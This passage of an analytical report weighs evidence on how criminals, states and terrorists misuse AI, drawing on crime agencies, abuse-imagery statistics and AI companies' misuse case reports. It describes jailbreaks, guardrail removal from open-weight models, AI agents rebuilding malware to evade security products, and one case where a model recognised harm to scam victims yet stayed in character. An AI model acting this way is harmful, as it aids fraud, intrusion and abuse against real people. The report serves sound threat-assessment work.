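| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | about −35% |

The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the count of reports, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the 14 percent rise. The 2024 figures of about 7,000 are calculated from that percentage and the 13 videos. Any of the three increases would be an honest headline figure. The fall in still images gets less attention, and it doesn't prove that offenders made fewer, because the foundation counts what it finds and a single report can contain a large collection. There is no reasonable doubt that video grew, although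 the percentage is so large mainly because the starting number was so small. Analysts placed 65 percent of the videos in the most serious legal category.

AI-generated images made up 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images that the foundation recorded in 2025. Confirmed reports of abuse material rose 7 percent, from 291,730 to 312,030, and the National Crime Agency attributes part of that rise to more AI imagery. Reports containing AI imagery rose by 298 and all confirmed reports by 20,300, so AI accounts for about 1.5 percent of the increase if the foundation counted both in the same way. The harm to an individual child can still be grave. The foundation's analysts found subscription sites that offered AI models based on the likenesses of known abuse victims.

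The count is probably too low, and may become less reliable as models improve. Analysts used to recognise synthetic images by their polished look. In 2025 they also found grainy, badly lit ones that resembled ordinary snapshots, and they often identified an image as synthetic only because they already knew the victim. Some AI-generated images must therefore have been counted as real photographs.

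Newer figures suggest that the problem continued to grow in 2026. According to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, a service that lets British children report sexual images of themselves received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures cover more than AI-generated images, since some of the suspected fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

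None of these counts separates altered open-weight models from commercial "nudifying" apps, which may never have had guardrails to remove. A change in British law could improve the evidence. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool for generating such imagery. Police investigating that offence have to examine the tool as well as the pictures. If they publish their findings, assessors could learn which models offenders alter and where they get them.

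Abuse imagery shows that people will go to the trouble of removing safeguards, share the results and find customers. It is a poor guide to how much damage a hacker or terrorist would do with an altered language model, because they would still face obstacles that no model removes.

### Warnings about states

Public evidence on states consists mostly of warnings. In a joint statement of 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, told leaders to act at once on the cyber risk from AI. They expect frontier models, the most capable available, to exceed the industry's current expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They said AI would improve defence "over time" but was already increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats.

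CyberScoop reports that the agencies expect hacking capabilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak to become broadly available within the year, despite the companies' efforts to restrict them. It also says that their statement does not specifically cite secret or classified sources for this conclusion. The agencies may well have such intelligence, but readers can't tell whether they relied on intercepted plans, tests of the models or published results.

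The statement urges people who run organisations to act, and it makes sense to judge it on that basis. A company loses little by strengthening its defences six months too early, so agencies have good reason to warn this audience on incomplete evidence. Someone deciding whether to publish a particular model needs a more precise forecast. "Months" could mean three or eleven, and "broadly available" could describe a hosted model with working guardrails or a download without any. The forecast is also limited to what models will be able to do. Predicting whether a hostile state will choose to use them, and against whom, requires a separate judgement about intent.

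The Five Eyes agencies' forecast is compatible with the National Crime Agency's finding that cybercriminals had become no more capable, because the two cover different periods. The National Crime Agency reviewed the year that ended in September 2025, while the Five Eyes agencies looked ahead from June 2026. An assessor who took either as a description of the present would be wrong by several months, which is a long time in this field.

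In September the NSA (2026), the FBI and the American cyber-defence agency CISA accused AI companies based in China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. The copier gets some of the original's ability without stealing its weights, and decides what guardrails the new model will have. If the accusation is correct, keeping the weights of the best models secret delays other countries less than it seems to, and the gap between closed and open-weight models may shrink faster when copiers publish their models' weights. Copying by a company is not evidence that an intelligence service has used the copy in an attack, and the American agencies also have an interest in protecting their country's commercial lead.

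The National Crime Agency judges it highly likely that some states, including Iran and Russia, have sought criminals' help, mainly so that they can deny responsibility. Europol finds that state-linked actors use cybercriminal networks for data theft, ransomware and attacks that overwhelm websites with traffic. It describes these actors as "customers among other customers" in a market where anyone can buy hacking as a service. Some of the criminals don't know whom they are working for.

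The profiles of a gang and a state service can therefore overlap. A government that wants to hide its involvement might prefer an altered model from a criminal seller to a better one of its own, because using the cheaper tool would suggest that somebody else was responsible. The crime figures must also include some unidentified state activity. The FBI describes job applicants who appear to disguise their voices in online interviews, possibly with deepfakes, and who generally seem to want access to an employer's computer network. It issued two public warnings about North Korean IT workers in 2025, but its account of the AI-related employment cases doesn't identify the applicants. Those cases cost victims about $13 million, but that figure is a bad measure of the damage if even a few of the applicants were working for a government.

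### Secrecy and the agencies' own interests

Intelligence agencies can't show their best evidence without revealing how they obtained it, and police can't publish details that would spoil a prosecution. Outsiders therefore have to take the most important claims on trust, and they can't tell whether two agencies that agree are relying on separate evidence. Some published claims that agree come from the same source. The National Crime Agency's figure of 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos is the Internet Watch Foundation's figure, apart from a difference of three, and Europol's statement about the dark-web market comes from a security company. An assessor who treated either pair of sources as confirming each other would be counting one observation twice.

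The same organisations want something from their readers, which gives each a reason to emphasise the growth of the problem. Europol uses its assessment to argue for longer retention of customers' data by online services, lawful access to that data and investment in AI by police forces. In his foreword to the British assessment, Biggar writes that the assessment's insight into the links between different crimes informed the government's decision to merge his agency with counter-terrorism policing. The Internet Watch Foundation published its record total alongside a poll in which 82 percent of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design.

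The agencies have a good reason to ask for access to data. Investigators often find that the records they need no longer exist, and missing records are also one reason nobody can count AI-assisted crimes properly. Waiting for complete statistics would mean acting after victims had been harmed. The agencies have also published facts that weaken their own case. The FBI gives the total that shows how small the AI-related share is, the National Crime Agency includes a table full of "no change" entries, and the foundation states that AI accounts for 1 percent of the images it acted on.

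An agency's interest in gaining money or powers is a better reason to check its claims than to dismiss them. Claims about arrests can be checked against the trials that follow, and a count with a published definition, such as the FBI's, can be recalculated. Forecasts and unsourced statements about what criminals "increasingly" do can't be checked in these ways, and their wording is also where the agency's interest could most easily have an effect.

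## What AI companies' case reports show

Police seldom see the conversations in which people ask an AI model for help with a crime, but AI companies hold this evidence. Several companies now publish selected cases, usually after banning the people involved. One of the fullest collections is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

### How a provider finds misuse and decides whom to tell

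The search usually starts with automated classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and block or flag anything that resembles known misuse. Investigators then examine the rest of the account. Outsiders can also prompt an inquiry, as when Anthropic found a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner.

A provider that checked only single messages would miss a great deal of misuse. One Chinese app studio used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to run invented profiles on more than 20 dating apps, and each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. In another case, a buyer for Russian customers was trying to get around European export controls. The individual requests were routine searches for suppliers and prices, and the scheme was recognizable only from the account's activity as a whole.

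Investigators link accounts by finding servers, aliases and login routes that their owners reuse. Shared servers helped Anthropic trace about 70 apparently independent news sites to one account, which it linked to a French advertising agency. It is harder to establish which government, if any, is behind an account. Anthropic says only that its attribution of one espionage operation is "consistent with public reporting" on a known Russian group. Stolen digital keys make attribution harder still, because the thief's requests appear to come from the legitimate customer.

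After investigating, Anthropic bans the accounts, adjusts its safeguards and shares what it knows with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which gives it plenty of discretion. It seems to choose whom to tell based on who can act. It told Apple and Google how the dating apps had avoided detection in their app stores, and told other AI developers that the studio was also using their models. For hacking cases, it publishes technical traces that defenders can look for in their own networks. For biology cases, it withholds the names of institutions and countries because the scientists may have meant no harm.

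### Uplift as speed, scale and depth

The cases come from activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. The people involved used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models in only one case, which involved distillation. Its safeguards and its limits on who can use Mythos may explain this, but a company can report only the misuse it detects.

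Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Depth seems to mean how far an actor gets into a target and how well they understand what they find there. The cases include striking examples of all three, but they don't measure uplift because they don't compare the results with what the same actors would have done without AI.

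| Measure | Example from the cases | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About three hours from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems | How long the same criminals took before they used AI |
| Scale | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks from the invented dating profiles | How many paid writers would have done the same work |
| Depth | Several days to work out the design of a drone's vision system from stolen software | How far the same spies would have got with ordinary tools |

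An uplift trial would measure how much AI helps attackers. Anthropic relies instead on its investigators' judgement that, a year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. The investigators track attackers professionally and may well be right, but an assessor can't determine from their judgement whether the gain was twofold or twentyfold.

Output is also a poor measure of harm. The dating profiles reached at least 25,000 people, but Anthropic doesn't say how much those people lost. It assesses its influence cases better, using an existing six-category scale to rate how far content spreads. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but reached only the second category, since few real people responded. The propagandist in the Central African Republic reached the fourth with the help of a local FM radio station and its listeners.

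### Two hacking operations and the campaign before them

The usual point of comparison is an espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025, in which a suspected state-sponsored group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the group set up Claude to carry out the attack instead of only advising on it. The model explored networks, broke into machines and selected which data to collect, with far less human intervention than in an ordinary intrusion.

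Anthropic uses the label GTG-20006 for the Russian-linked operation in its 2026 cases, and says its attribution fits public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard. The targets were mainly Ukrainian and European ministries, military and intelligence bodies, embassies and drone makers. Anthropic counts more than 20 targeted organisations but may not count every scan as targeting, since it also mentions scans of more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies. The group took mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

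AI played a part at every stage, from listing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operator mostly revised the agents' instructions, but people still chose each target. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, then adds that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". The case shows that the group automated the rebuilding, but not how often it outpaced new detections.

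GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it. One technology provider lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, the criminals reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Another affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says that AI agents did "nearly all of the work", but doesn't explain how it estimated their share.

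The affiliates also stole their victims' keys to AI services and ran further attacks with them. They used one key for about three weeks. Using stolen keys saved them money and made their activity appear to come from a paying customer, whose records would have shown little more than a large bill.

Anthropic concludes that the way of working it saw in a November 2025 campaign has spread to every class of actor it investigated. This is the most important change since that campaign. Besides spies and extortionists, the actors include a Chinese-speaking group with at least two undergraduates, which targeted about fifty organisations, and a lone French-speaking activist who got into at least 14 of 42 political and media targets.

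Anthropic goes further when it writes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases support this less well. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Midnight Blizzard was also experienced. One of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The activist is the best example of a small actor with a large effect, but Anthropic doesn't establish what that person could do beforehand. In the terms of Zhang's taxonomy, these cases show that AI can replace organisation, because one person does the work of a team, but they provide much less evidence about whether it can replace domain knowledge.

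### A wider sample of banned accounts

Guru and colleagues give some idea of how typical such operations are. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most users wanted help with preparation, with 69 percent using Claude to develop tools, mainly malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. By contrast, AI carried out or directed the attack itself in most of the hacking operations that Anthropic chose to describe in September.

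Part of that contrast may be a real change, since the September cases run five months later, but most of it probably comes from how the cases and accounts were selected. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. The 832 accounts are also a selection, because the researchers kept only those with enough detail to classify.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. If the points were multiplied, as in the simple formula for expected loss, a zero for any part would make the whole score zero. Because they are added, an account with working malware but no known victim can still attract attention. This is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but the score isn't a probability, and Guru and colleagues say it doesn't predict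 whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also say that a growing number of actors use AI for hacking, but a changing share within a chosen sample can't establish that, because the sample could have grown riskier while the total number of hackers stayed the same.

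### Five biology cases and the problem of intent

In the biology cases Anthropic knew what its users were doing in some detail and still couldn't tell what they were doing it for.

1. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that could make it spread more easily or escape immunity. A military institute was to do the work. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude.
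2. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models confined this person to some of Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged that they gave mainly clerical help.
3. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. It took about an hour. Classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
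4. A researcher in a state-supported programme built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new versions. The stated goal was painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules act on the same targets as paralysing agents.
5. A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not assert that any of these people intended harm. Work on how a virus spreads can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the requests may be identical until very late in the work. The company also warns that Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed their work was basic or defensive science. An assessor looking for harmful intent would not have found it in such researchers, only in the people who ran the programme.

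Each of the researchers had hidden something. But Anthropic doesn't offer its services in the countries concerned, so every scientist there who wants to use Claude has to disguise their location, whatever the purpose. Hiding one's country is therefore evidence of a strong wish to use the model, but almost no evidence of why. The vague progress reports are somewhat more suspicious, though researchers also hide unpublished discoveries from rivals.

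Anthropic argues that users who are openly malicious are often unsophisticated, since capable ones hide their purpose. This is plausible, but if assessors treat threats as evidence of bad intent and innocent explanations as evidence of skilful deception, no conversation could clear anyone. Assessors need evidence from outside the conversation, such as what the laboratory has bought, who pays for the work and whether the results appear in journals.

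In a broader search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of what it calls adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. The company concludes that state-linked scientists routinely evade its controls, but it does not treat the cases as a sign that an attack is near, which is a fair reading. For this reason, it wants checks on accounts and institutions as well as classifiers, which can detect a dangerous subject but cannot tell whether the user intends harm.

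### Reports from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI has given more prominence to propaganda and scams. Its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, found that criminals and spies were fitting AI into their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it. Its examples included a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. The February 2026 report of the same title likewise found that threat actors typically combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other familiar tools.

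The latest of these publications, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared in October 2026 and covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. The Russian operation used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what the centre published was original work by local employees, who apparently did not know who they were working for.

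The tone of Google's reports changed much more during 2026. In February, Google described groups only beginning to show interest in AI agents. By May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) referred to "industrial-scale" use. The same month, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had for the first time found an attacker with an exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The exploit worked against a previously unknown software flaw. Google's September findings, covered in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, include a mass theft of login details that attackers planned, built and carried out with AI agents in under six hours.

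In November Google announced what it believes is the first cyber attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that monitored security updates to common software, identified the flaws they fixed, and attacked organisations that might not yet have installed them. The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. People still built the system and supplied its access to AI models, so "fully automated" applies only to the intrusion. The tools also left conspicuous traces.

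Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well be a cause, but the count covers all attackers, and one month is weak evidence of a trend. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs, probably AI-generated, appeared within days. Most did not work, so counting them as attacks would have greatly exaggerated the danger.

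In its annual defence report for July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) finds that attacks are getting faster, that sophisticated capabilities cost less, and that AI agents are "beginning" to automate more of an attack. According to Geller (2026), the changes include automated ransomware attacks.

| Company | Main source of evidence | Emphasis in 2026 | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use of its own models | Hacking, influence, fraud, biology and others | Carries out much of the work, while people choose targets |
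| OpenAI | Use of its own models | Influence operations and scams | Assists people who also use older methods |
| Google | Use of its own models, and investigations of victims' networks | Hacking | Moved during the year from assistance to an unattended attack |
| Microsoft | Security data from customers' email, accounts and devices | Hacking and organised cybercrime | Starting to automate more stages |

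### New abilities and cheaper versions of old ones

The companies largely agree that AI has made existing kinds of attack faster and cheaper. Anthropic says that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique. Constantin (2026) sums up these cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones" in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

That summary needs correcting because three cases involved previously undocumented software flaws. The French-speaking activist used one, the group with the students found several in a security product, and Google's AI-developed exploit also relied on a new flaw. These flaws were of familiar kinds, so a defender would recognise the type of attack but have no fix ready. Finding such flaws used to require scarce experts, so a group that can now do it has gained a new ability, even if others already had it.

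The companies disagree most over how far AI has changed the way attacks are organised. OpenAI reported that actors were not building new methods around AI, and only a month later Anthropic published a report on a campaign that had done so. These findings can both be correct, because automation should advance faster in hacking than in influence operations. Propagandists have to persuade people, and it takes time to find an audience and seem trustworthy. Hackers deal mostly with computers, which respond at once, so an AI agent can check whether each step worked. The cases from 2026 fit that expectation.

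### Models on private computers

Providers can't see models on private computers, so these reports cover people who removed the guardrails from a private copy far less well than people who got past the guardrails of hosted models or used hosted models under false names. The automated attack that Otto describes used both hosted and locally run models. Google could examine it because the attackers' server held evidence of the operation. If Google had relied on records of its own models' use, it might have seen only fragments of the attack, or nothing.

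Better guardrails can enlarge this blind spot. Suppose a provider bans 100 hackers in one year and 60 in the next. The number of hackers may have fallen, or 40 may have moved to models that nobody monitors. In Anthropic's first biology case, the people running the platform responded to refusals by sending sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic's records alone would have shown this as a successful block. After Anthropic banned them, they were back within days.

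AI companies also cannot see some uses of the models they host. The same platform used a service that keeps no record of conversations, which protects honest customers' secrets but also hides misuse. Companies can't follow influence operations once the content leaves the model, so investigators depend on journalists and social media companies to learn what happened next.

AI companies may be able to detect somewhat more of this misuse than criminal advertising implies. In February Google reported that Xanthorox, a service marketed as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The dark-web market in unfiltered models that Europol describes may include other services like this, and the commercial providers could detect them and cut off their access. But a single case is little evidence of how many such services exist, or of how many people download a model themselves instead.

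### Company interests and outside support

These companies are judging their own products, so they have reasons both to exaggerate misuse and to understate it. A frightening case makes a model seem powerful, but admitting serious harm can lead to lawsuits and regulation. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the November findings together with a Google security product. Microsoft also sells security products. Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors in its distillation chapter, and its biology chapter supports the vetting schemes it favours.

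Some details are more credible because they embarrass the company that published them. Anthropic discloses that Claude wrote much of the code that sent refused biology requests elsewhere. It also reports that in a few sampled conversations on the dating apps, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, including to people in acute distress, but the model stayed in character.

Outside evidence supports the central claim about hacking. In July 2026 Microsoft's investigators separately published the method that GTG-20006 used to reach hotel guests through their Wi-Fi. This confirms part of the operation, but not AI's role in it. Google's investigators find traces of AI-run attacks in the use of Google's models and also on the attackers' own servers. It is therefore safe to conclude that AI agents now carry out substantial parts of real intrusions, for criminals as well as states. Small groups can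 probably also handle more victims at once, as several operations show, though nobody has measured the gain.

The reports can't show how common such attacks are, because they include only the cases that companies caught and chose to publish. They give even less support to the claim that AI lets unskilled people do what a state can, since so many of the people in the cases had skills or experienced associates. In biology, the reports show strong demand for AI among scientists whose work could be dangerous, but they show no weapons project.

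Anthropic's newer cases began in December 2025, after the National Crime Agency's reporting year had ended, so they neither confirm nor contradict the agency's finding that cybercriminals had become no more capable. If AI-run attacks have become common since then, the agency's next assessment should begin to show it.

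## Judging whether an actor would use AI, and by which route

The companies' case reports cover people who had already chosen to use AI, so analysts also have to judge who else will choose it, and whether they will use a hosted model or a private one. Analysts infer these intentions from what people say, what they buy and which tools they have chosen before.

### Words, purchases and habits

Statements are the easiest evidence to collect, but they take little effort to make. In June 2025 the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, ISKP, described AI in its magazine as a personal religious duty. It soon withdrew that phrase as a mistake but kept the rest of the article. Broekaert and Clarke (2026), in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, found the magazine's advice on AI shallow. The magazine suggested asking a chatbot for business ideas, such as a modest-fashion label,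 and none of the articles dealt with planning attacks. An assessor can conclude that ISKP's propagandists approve of AI but worry about surveillance, since they cautiously recommended a chatbot whose maker promises not to collect personal data.

Supporters are less guarded. Broekaert and Clarke searched the open channels of the Islamic State's main chat server in five languages and found users trying to get help from chatbots with explosives and cyber attacks. Others proposed having a chatbot write software for drones but shared no code. Broekaert and Clarke call the intent evident, which is a strong conclusion to draw from anonymous users who may be boasting. The conversations are more useful as an early warning, because Islamic State supporters usually try a technology before the official media endorse it. The magazine's silence about attacks is therefore not very reassuring.

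Purchases tend to be better evidence of intent than questions, because they cost money, can expose the buyer, and far fewer people acquire explosive precursors in bulk than ask odd questions about explosives. In May 2025 a man named Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. According to iNFOnews.ca's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*, a federal complaint alleges that in January he had asked an AI chat application how to create the most powerful blast. That month an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, shipped him 180 pounds of an explosive precursor, and Park paid for another 90 pounds in the days before the attack. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that Park also spent two weeks visiting him.

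Purchases reveal much less about whether someone is using AI. Downloading a model is free, a chatbot subscription looks like anybody else's, and a computer that can run a model at home is also suitable for gaming. An assessor may therefore be fairly sure that someone is preparing an attack without knowing whether they are using AI to do it.

The tools that extremists have chosen in the past help to fill that gap. Broekaert and Clarke cite the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, who argues that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and available off the shelf. A hosted chatbot meets these conditions except that it is hard to hide from its provider, while a private model is easier to hide but harder to use.

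Reliability also matters. A failed experiment can expose a whole network, so a group with a dependable method needs a good reason to change it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

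Intent also varies with the type of harm. CSIS argues that most terrorist groups have shown little interest in biological weapons that kill indiscriminately, partly because even the Islamic State has supporters it would not want to infect. Cults and people who want society to collapse have no such supporters to protect. Evidence that a group uses chatbots to translate propaganda is therefore of very little use in judging whether it would ask one for help with a biological weapon.

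### How the routes look to three actors

An actor has reason to give up a stronger hosted model for a private one when

chance of detection × cost of detection > advantage of the hosted model

Suppose a fraud gang earns £20,000 a month more with a hosted model than with the best private one (all figures here are invented). If the provider has a 30 percent chance of closing the gang's account each month, and a new account costs £500, the expected cost of detection is £150 a month, so the gang keeps using the hosted model. A terrorist cell could lose everything if the provider alerted the police, so even a 2 percent chance of that might outweigh the benefit of better answers.

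| Route | Fraud gang | Terrorist cell | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, by deception or under a false name | Strong and cheap, and most requests resemble office work | Easiest to use, but one report to the police can end the plot | Strong, but reveals the service's interests to a foreign company |
| Altered open-weight model | Useful where refusals slow the work, and available from sellers | Private if the cell runs it, but weaker, and somebody needs the skill and hardware | Private, easy to retrain, and hard to trace to one country |
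| Its own model | Costs far more than it would earn | Out of reach | Possible for the richest states |
| Probable choice | Hosted, with an altered model in reserve | Hosted for the impulsive, private for the careful | Different routes for different tasks |

A criminal gang's choice is the easiest to predict. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) describes organised criminals as pragmatists with few ideological limits on the technology they use, and finds that they adopted AI faster than terrorists did. If a hosted model refuses a request, they can turn to the market in language models sold to criminals.

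Whether and how a terrorist cell uses AI depends mainly on the risk its members believe they are running. One user on the Islamic State's server recommended models that run on a private computer because an AI company "may report you to the feds". A cell that buys access to an altered model on somebody else's computer loses this advantage, because the seller can read its questions and might be an informer or a thief. To keep its questions private, the cell has to run the model itself. That has become easier, and Broekaert and Clarke note that even people without technical training are increasingly able to customise such models.

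Many would-be attackers don't seem to make this calculation. Someone who expects to die, as the Palm Springs bomber did, is less afraid of leaving evidence. Others may never think about it, or may rightly suspect that nobody will act on what they leave. Broekaert and Clarke judge that OpenAI failed to respond properly to conversations it had flagged before a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. People who avoid AI can also be caught. In September 2025, ordinary internet searches led Belgian authorities to two young men who were trying to make explosives, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026).

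A novice may also find a hosted model permissive enough. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In a separate test, the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models. DW reported that the group judged 32 percent of the results "genuinely usable". These findings suggest that an impulsive attacker is less likely to go to the trouble of finding an altered model, although neither test measured whether anyone could have carried out an attack with the answers.

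A state service has the widest choice of routes. For secret work, most services would find it cheaper to retrain an open-weight model than to build their own. But an assessor shouldn't rule out a service using foreign hosted models, since the Russian-linked group in Anthropic's cases used Claude against governments. The group presumably thought the results were worth the risk of exposure.

States could also pass AI tools to armed groups they sponsor. CSIS thinks sponsors will mostly limit this to influence operations, cyber disruption and targeted support. Sponsors prefer actions they can deny, and a group with advanced AI might develop abilities its sponsor doesn't want it to have.

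### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Researchers agree that documented cases became more common in 2025. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) surveys that year's incidents, and Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the uses it found as learning, visualising scenarios and refining tactics. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI, though its analysis covers twelve.

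Much more is known about some of the cases below than others. Wells describes the cases in Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York; Broekaert and Clarke describe the one in Vienna; CSIS describes the one in Delhi; and ICCT describes the one in Montreal.

| Case | Basis for the claim | Reported use of AI | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025: a man died by suicide in a vehicle explosion | Law enforcement | Planning and the explosive device | Whether it was terrorism, and whether he needed the help |
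| Vienna, April 2025: arrest of an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser | Chat logs that investigators found | Violent fantasies and questions about explosives | How he got past the safeguards, if he did |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025: school stabbing by a 16-year-old | Researchers' accounts | Drafting a manifesto and preparing the attack | Whether it changed the attack |
| New York, June 2025: a homemade bomb on subway tracks | The suspect's own statement | Help in making the device | What he asked and what he received |
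| Delhi, November 2025: deadly bombing | Indian investigators' charge sheet | Learning how to make an explosive device | How much came from ChatGPT and how much from YouTube |
| Montreal, August 2026: arrest of a teenager over a suspected school plot | Police allegation | Possible planning | Nearly everything |

The Delhi case is among the most serious, because the accused had links to al-Qaeda's branch in the Indian subcontinent and the attack killed people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making, but according to CSIS the charge sheet lists YouTube as well. An assessor of uplift needs to know whether the accused would have failed without the chatbot. A charge sheet doesn't normally show this, because a prosecutor needs to prove only that the accused sought the knowledge.

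The model's influence is equally hard to isolate in the Finnish case. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the attacker explained in a purported manifesto that he chose girls because he thought they were easier targets and liked the idea of hurting them. The motive was clearly his own, and a stabbing takes little technical knowledge.

By September 2025, Wells had found no public case in which AI provided a capability that would have been difficult to get another way. The later cases in the table don't clearly overturn that finding, but they don't confirm it either, because police rarely publish a chatbot's answers. Investigators can learn from chat logs what a suspect asked, and perhaps when. To show that the model helped more than an ordinary search would have, they would also need evidence such as an earlier failure that the suspect corrected by following the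 model's advice.

The strongest evidence of organised use comes from Nigeria. Ingram's *The handler was the app* reports that Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. ADF Magazine reported that they described specialised units, internal training and tools such as ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. "We used it a lot," one of them told Juelich. Training members to use these tools shows that the groups' interest went well beyond curiosity.

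Former members also said that AI had improved their explosive devices. They were in a position to know, but they were recalling events after leaving, and nobody can check how the devices would have turned out without the model. A faction also used AI to work out how to jump trenches on motorcycles, as in a film. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports eighteen deaths and eight successful jumps in training, which suggests that the fighters still had to develop the practical skill themselves once they had a method from the model. Some of those interviewed also said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, although its known use of AI remains conventional.

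### The dispute over terrorism

CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It argues that many of the more alarming claims rest on worst-case speculation instead of demonstrated use, and that AI will most likely make low-level attackers modestly more competent. Europol's figures are consistent with this. Its member states reported 45 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in 2025, down from 58 the year before. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with blades. Europol reports that extremists use AI for preliminary research, but better research adds little to a knife attack on strangers.

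Wells gives another reason for restraint. If terrorists adopted AI slowly because it was expensive or difficult, criminals should have been slow as well, but they weren't. He also doubts that ageing leaders explain the difference, since old and hierarchical criminal groups took up AI too. One remaining explanation is that AI has so far been less useful to terrorists than to fraudsters. A fraud gang gains from every extra message it sends, while a terrorist group may want only a few attacks and already have the means to carry them out.

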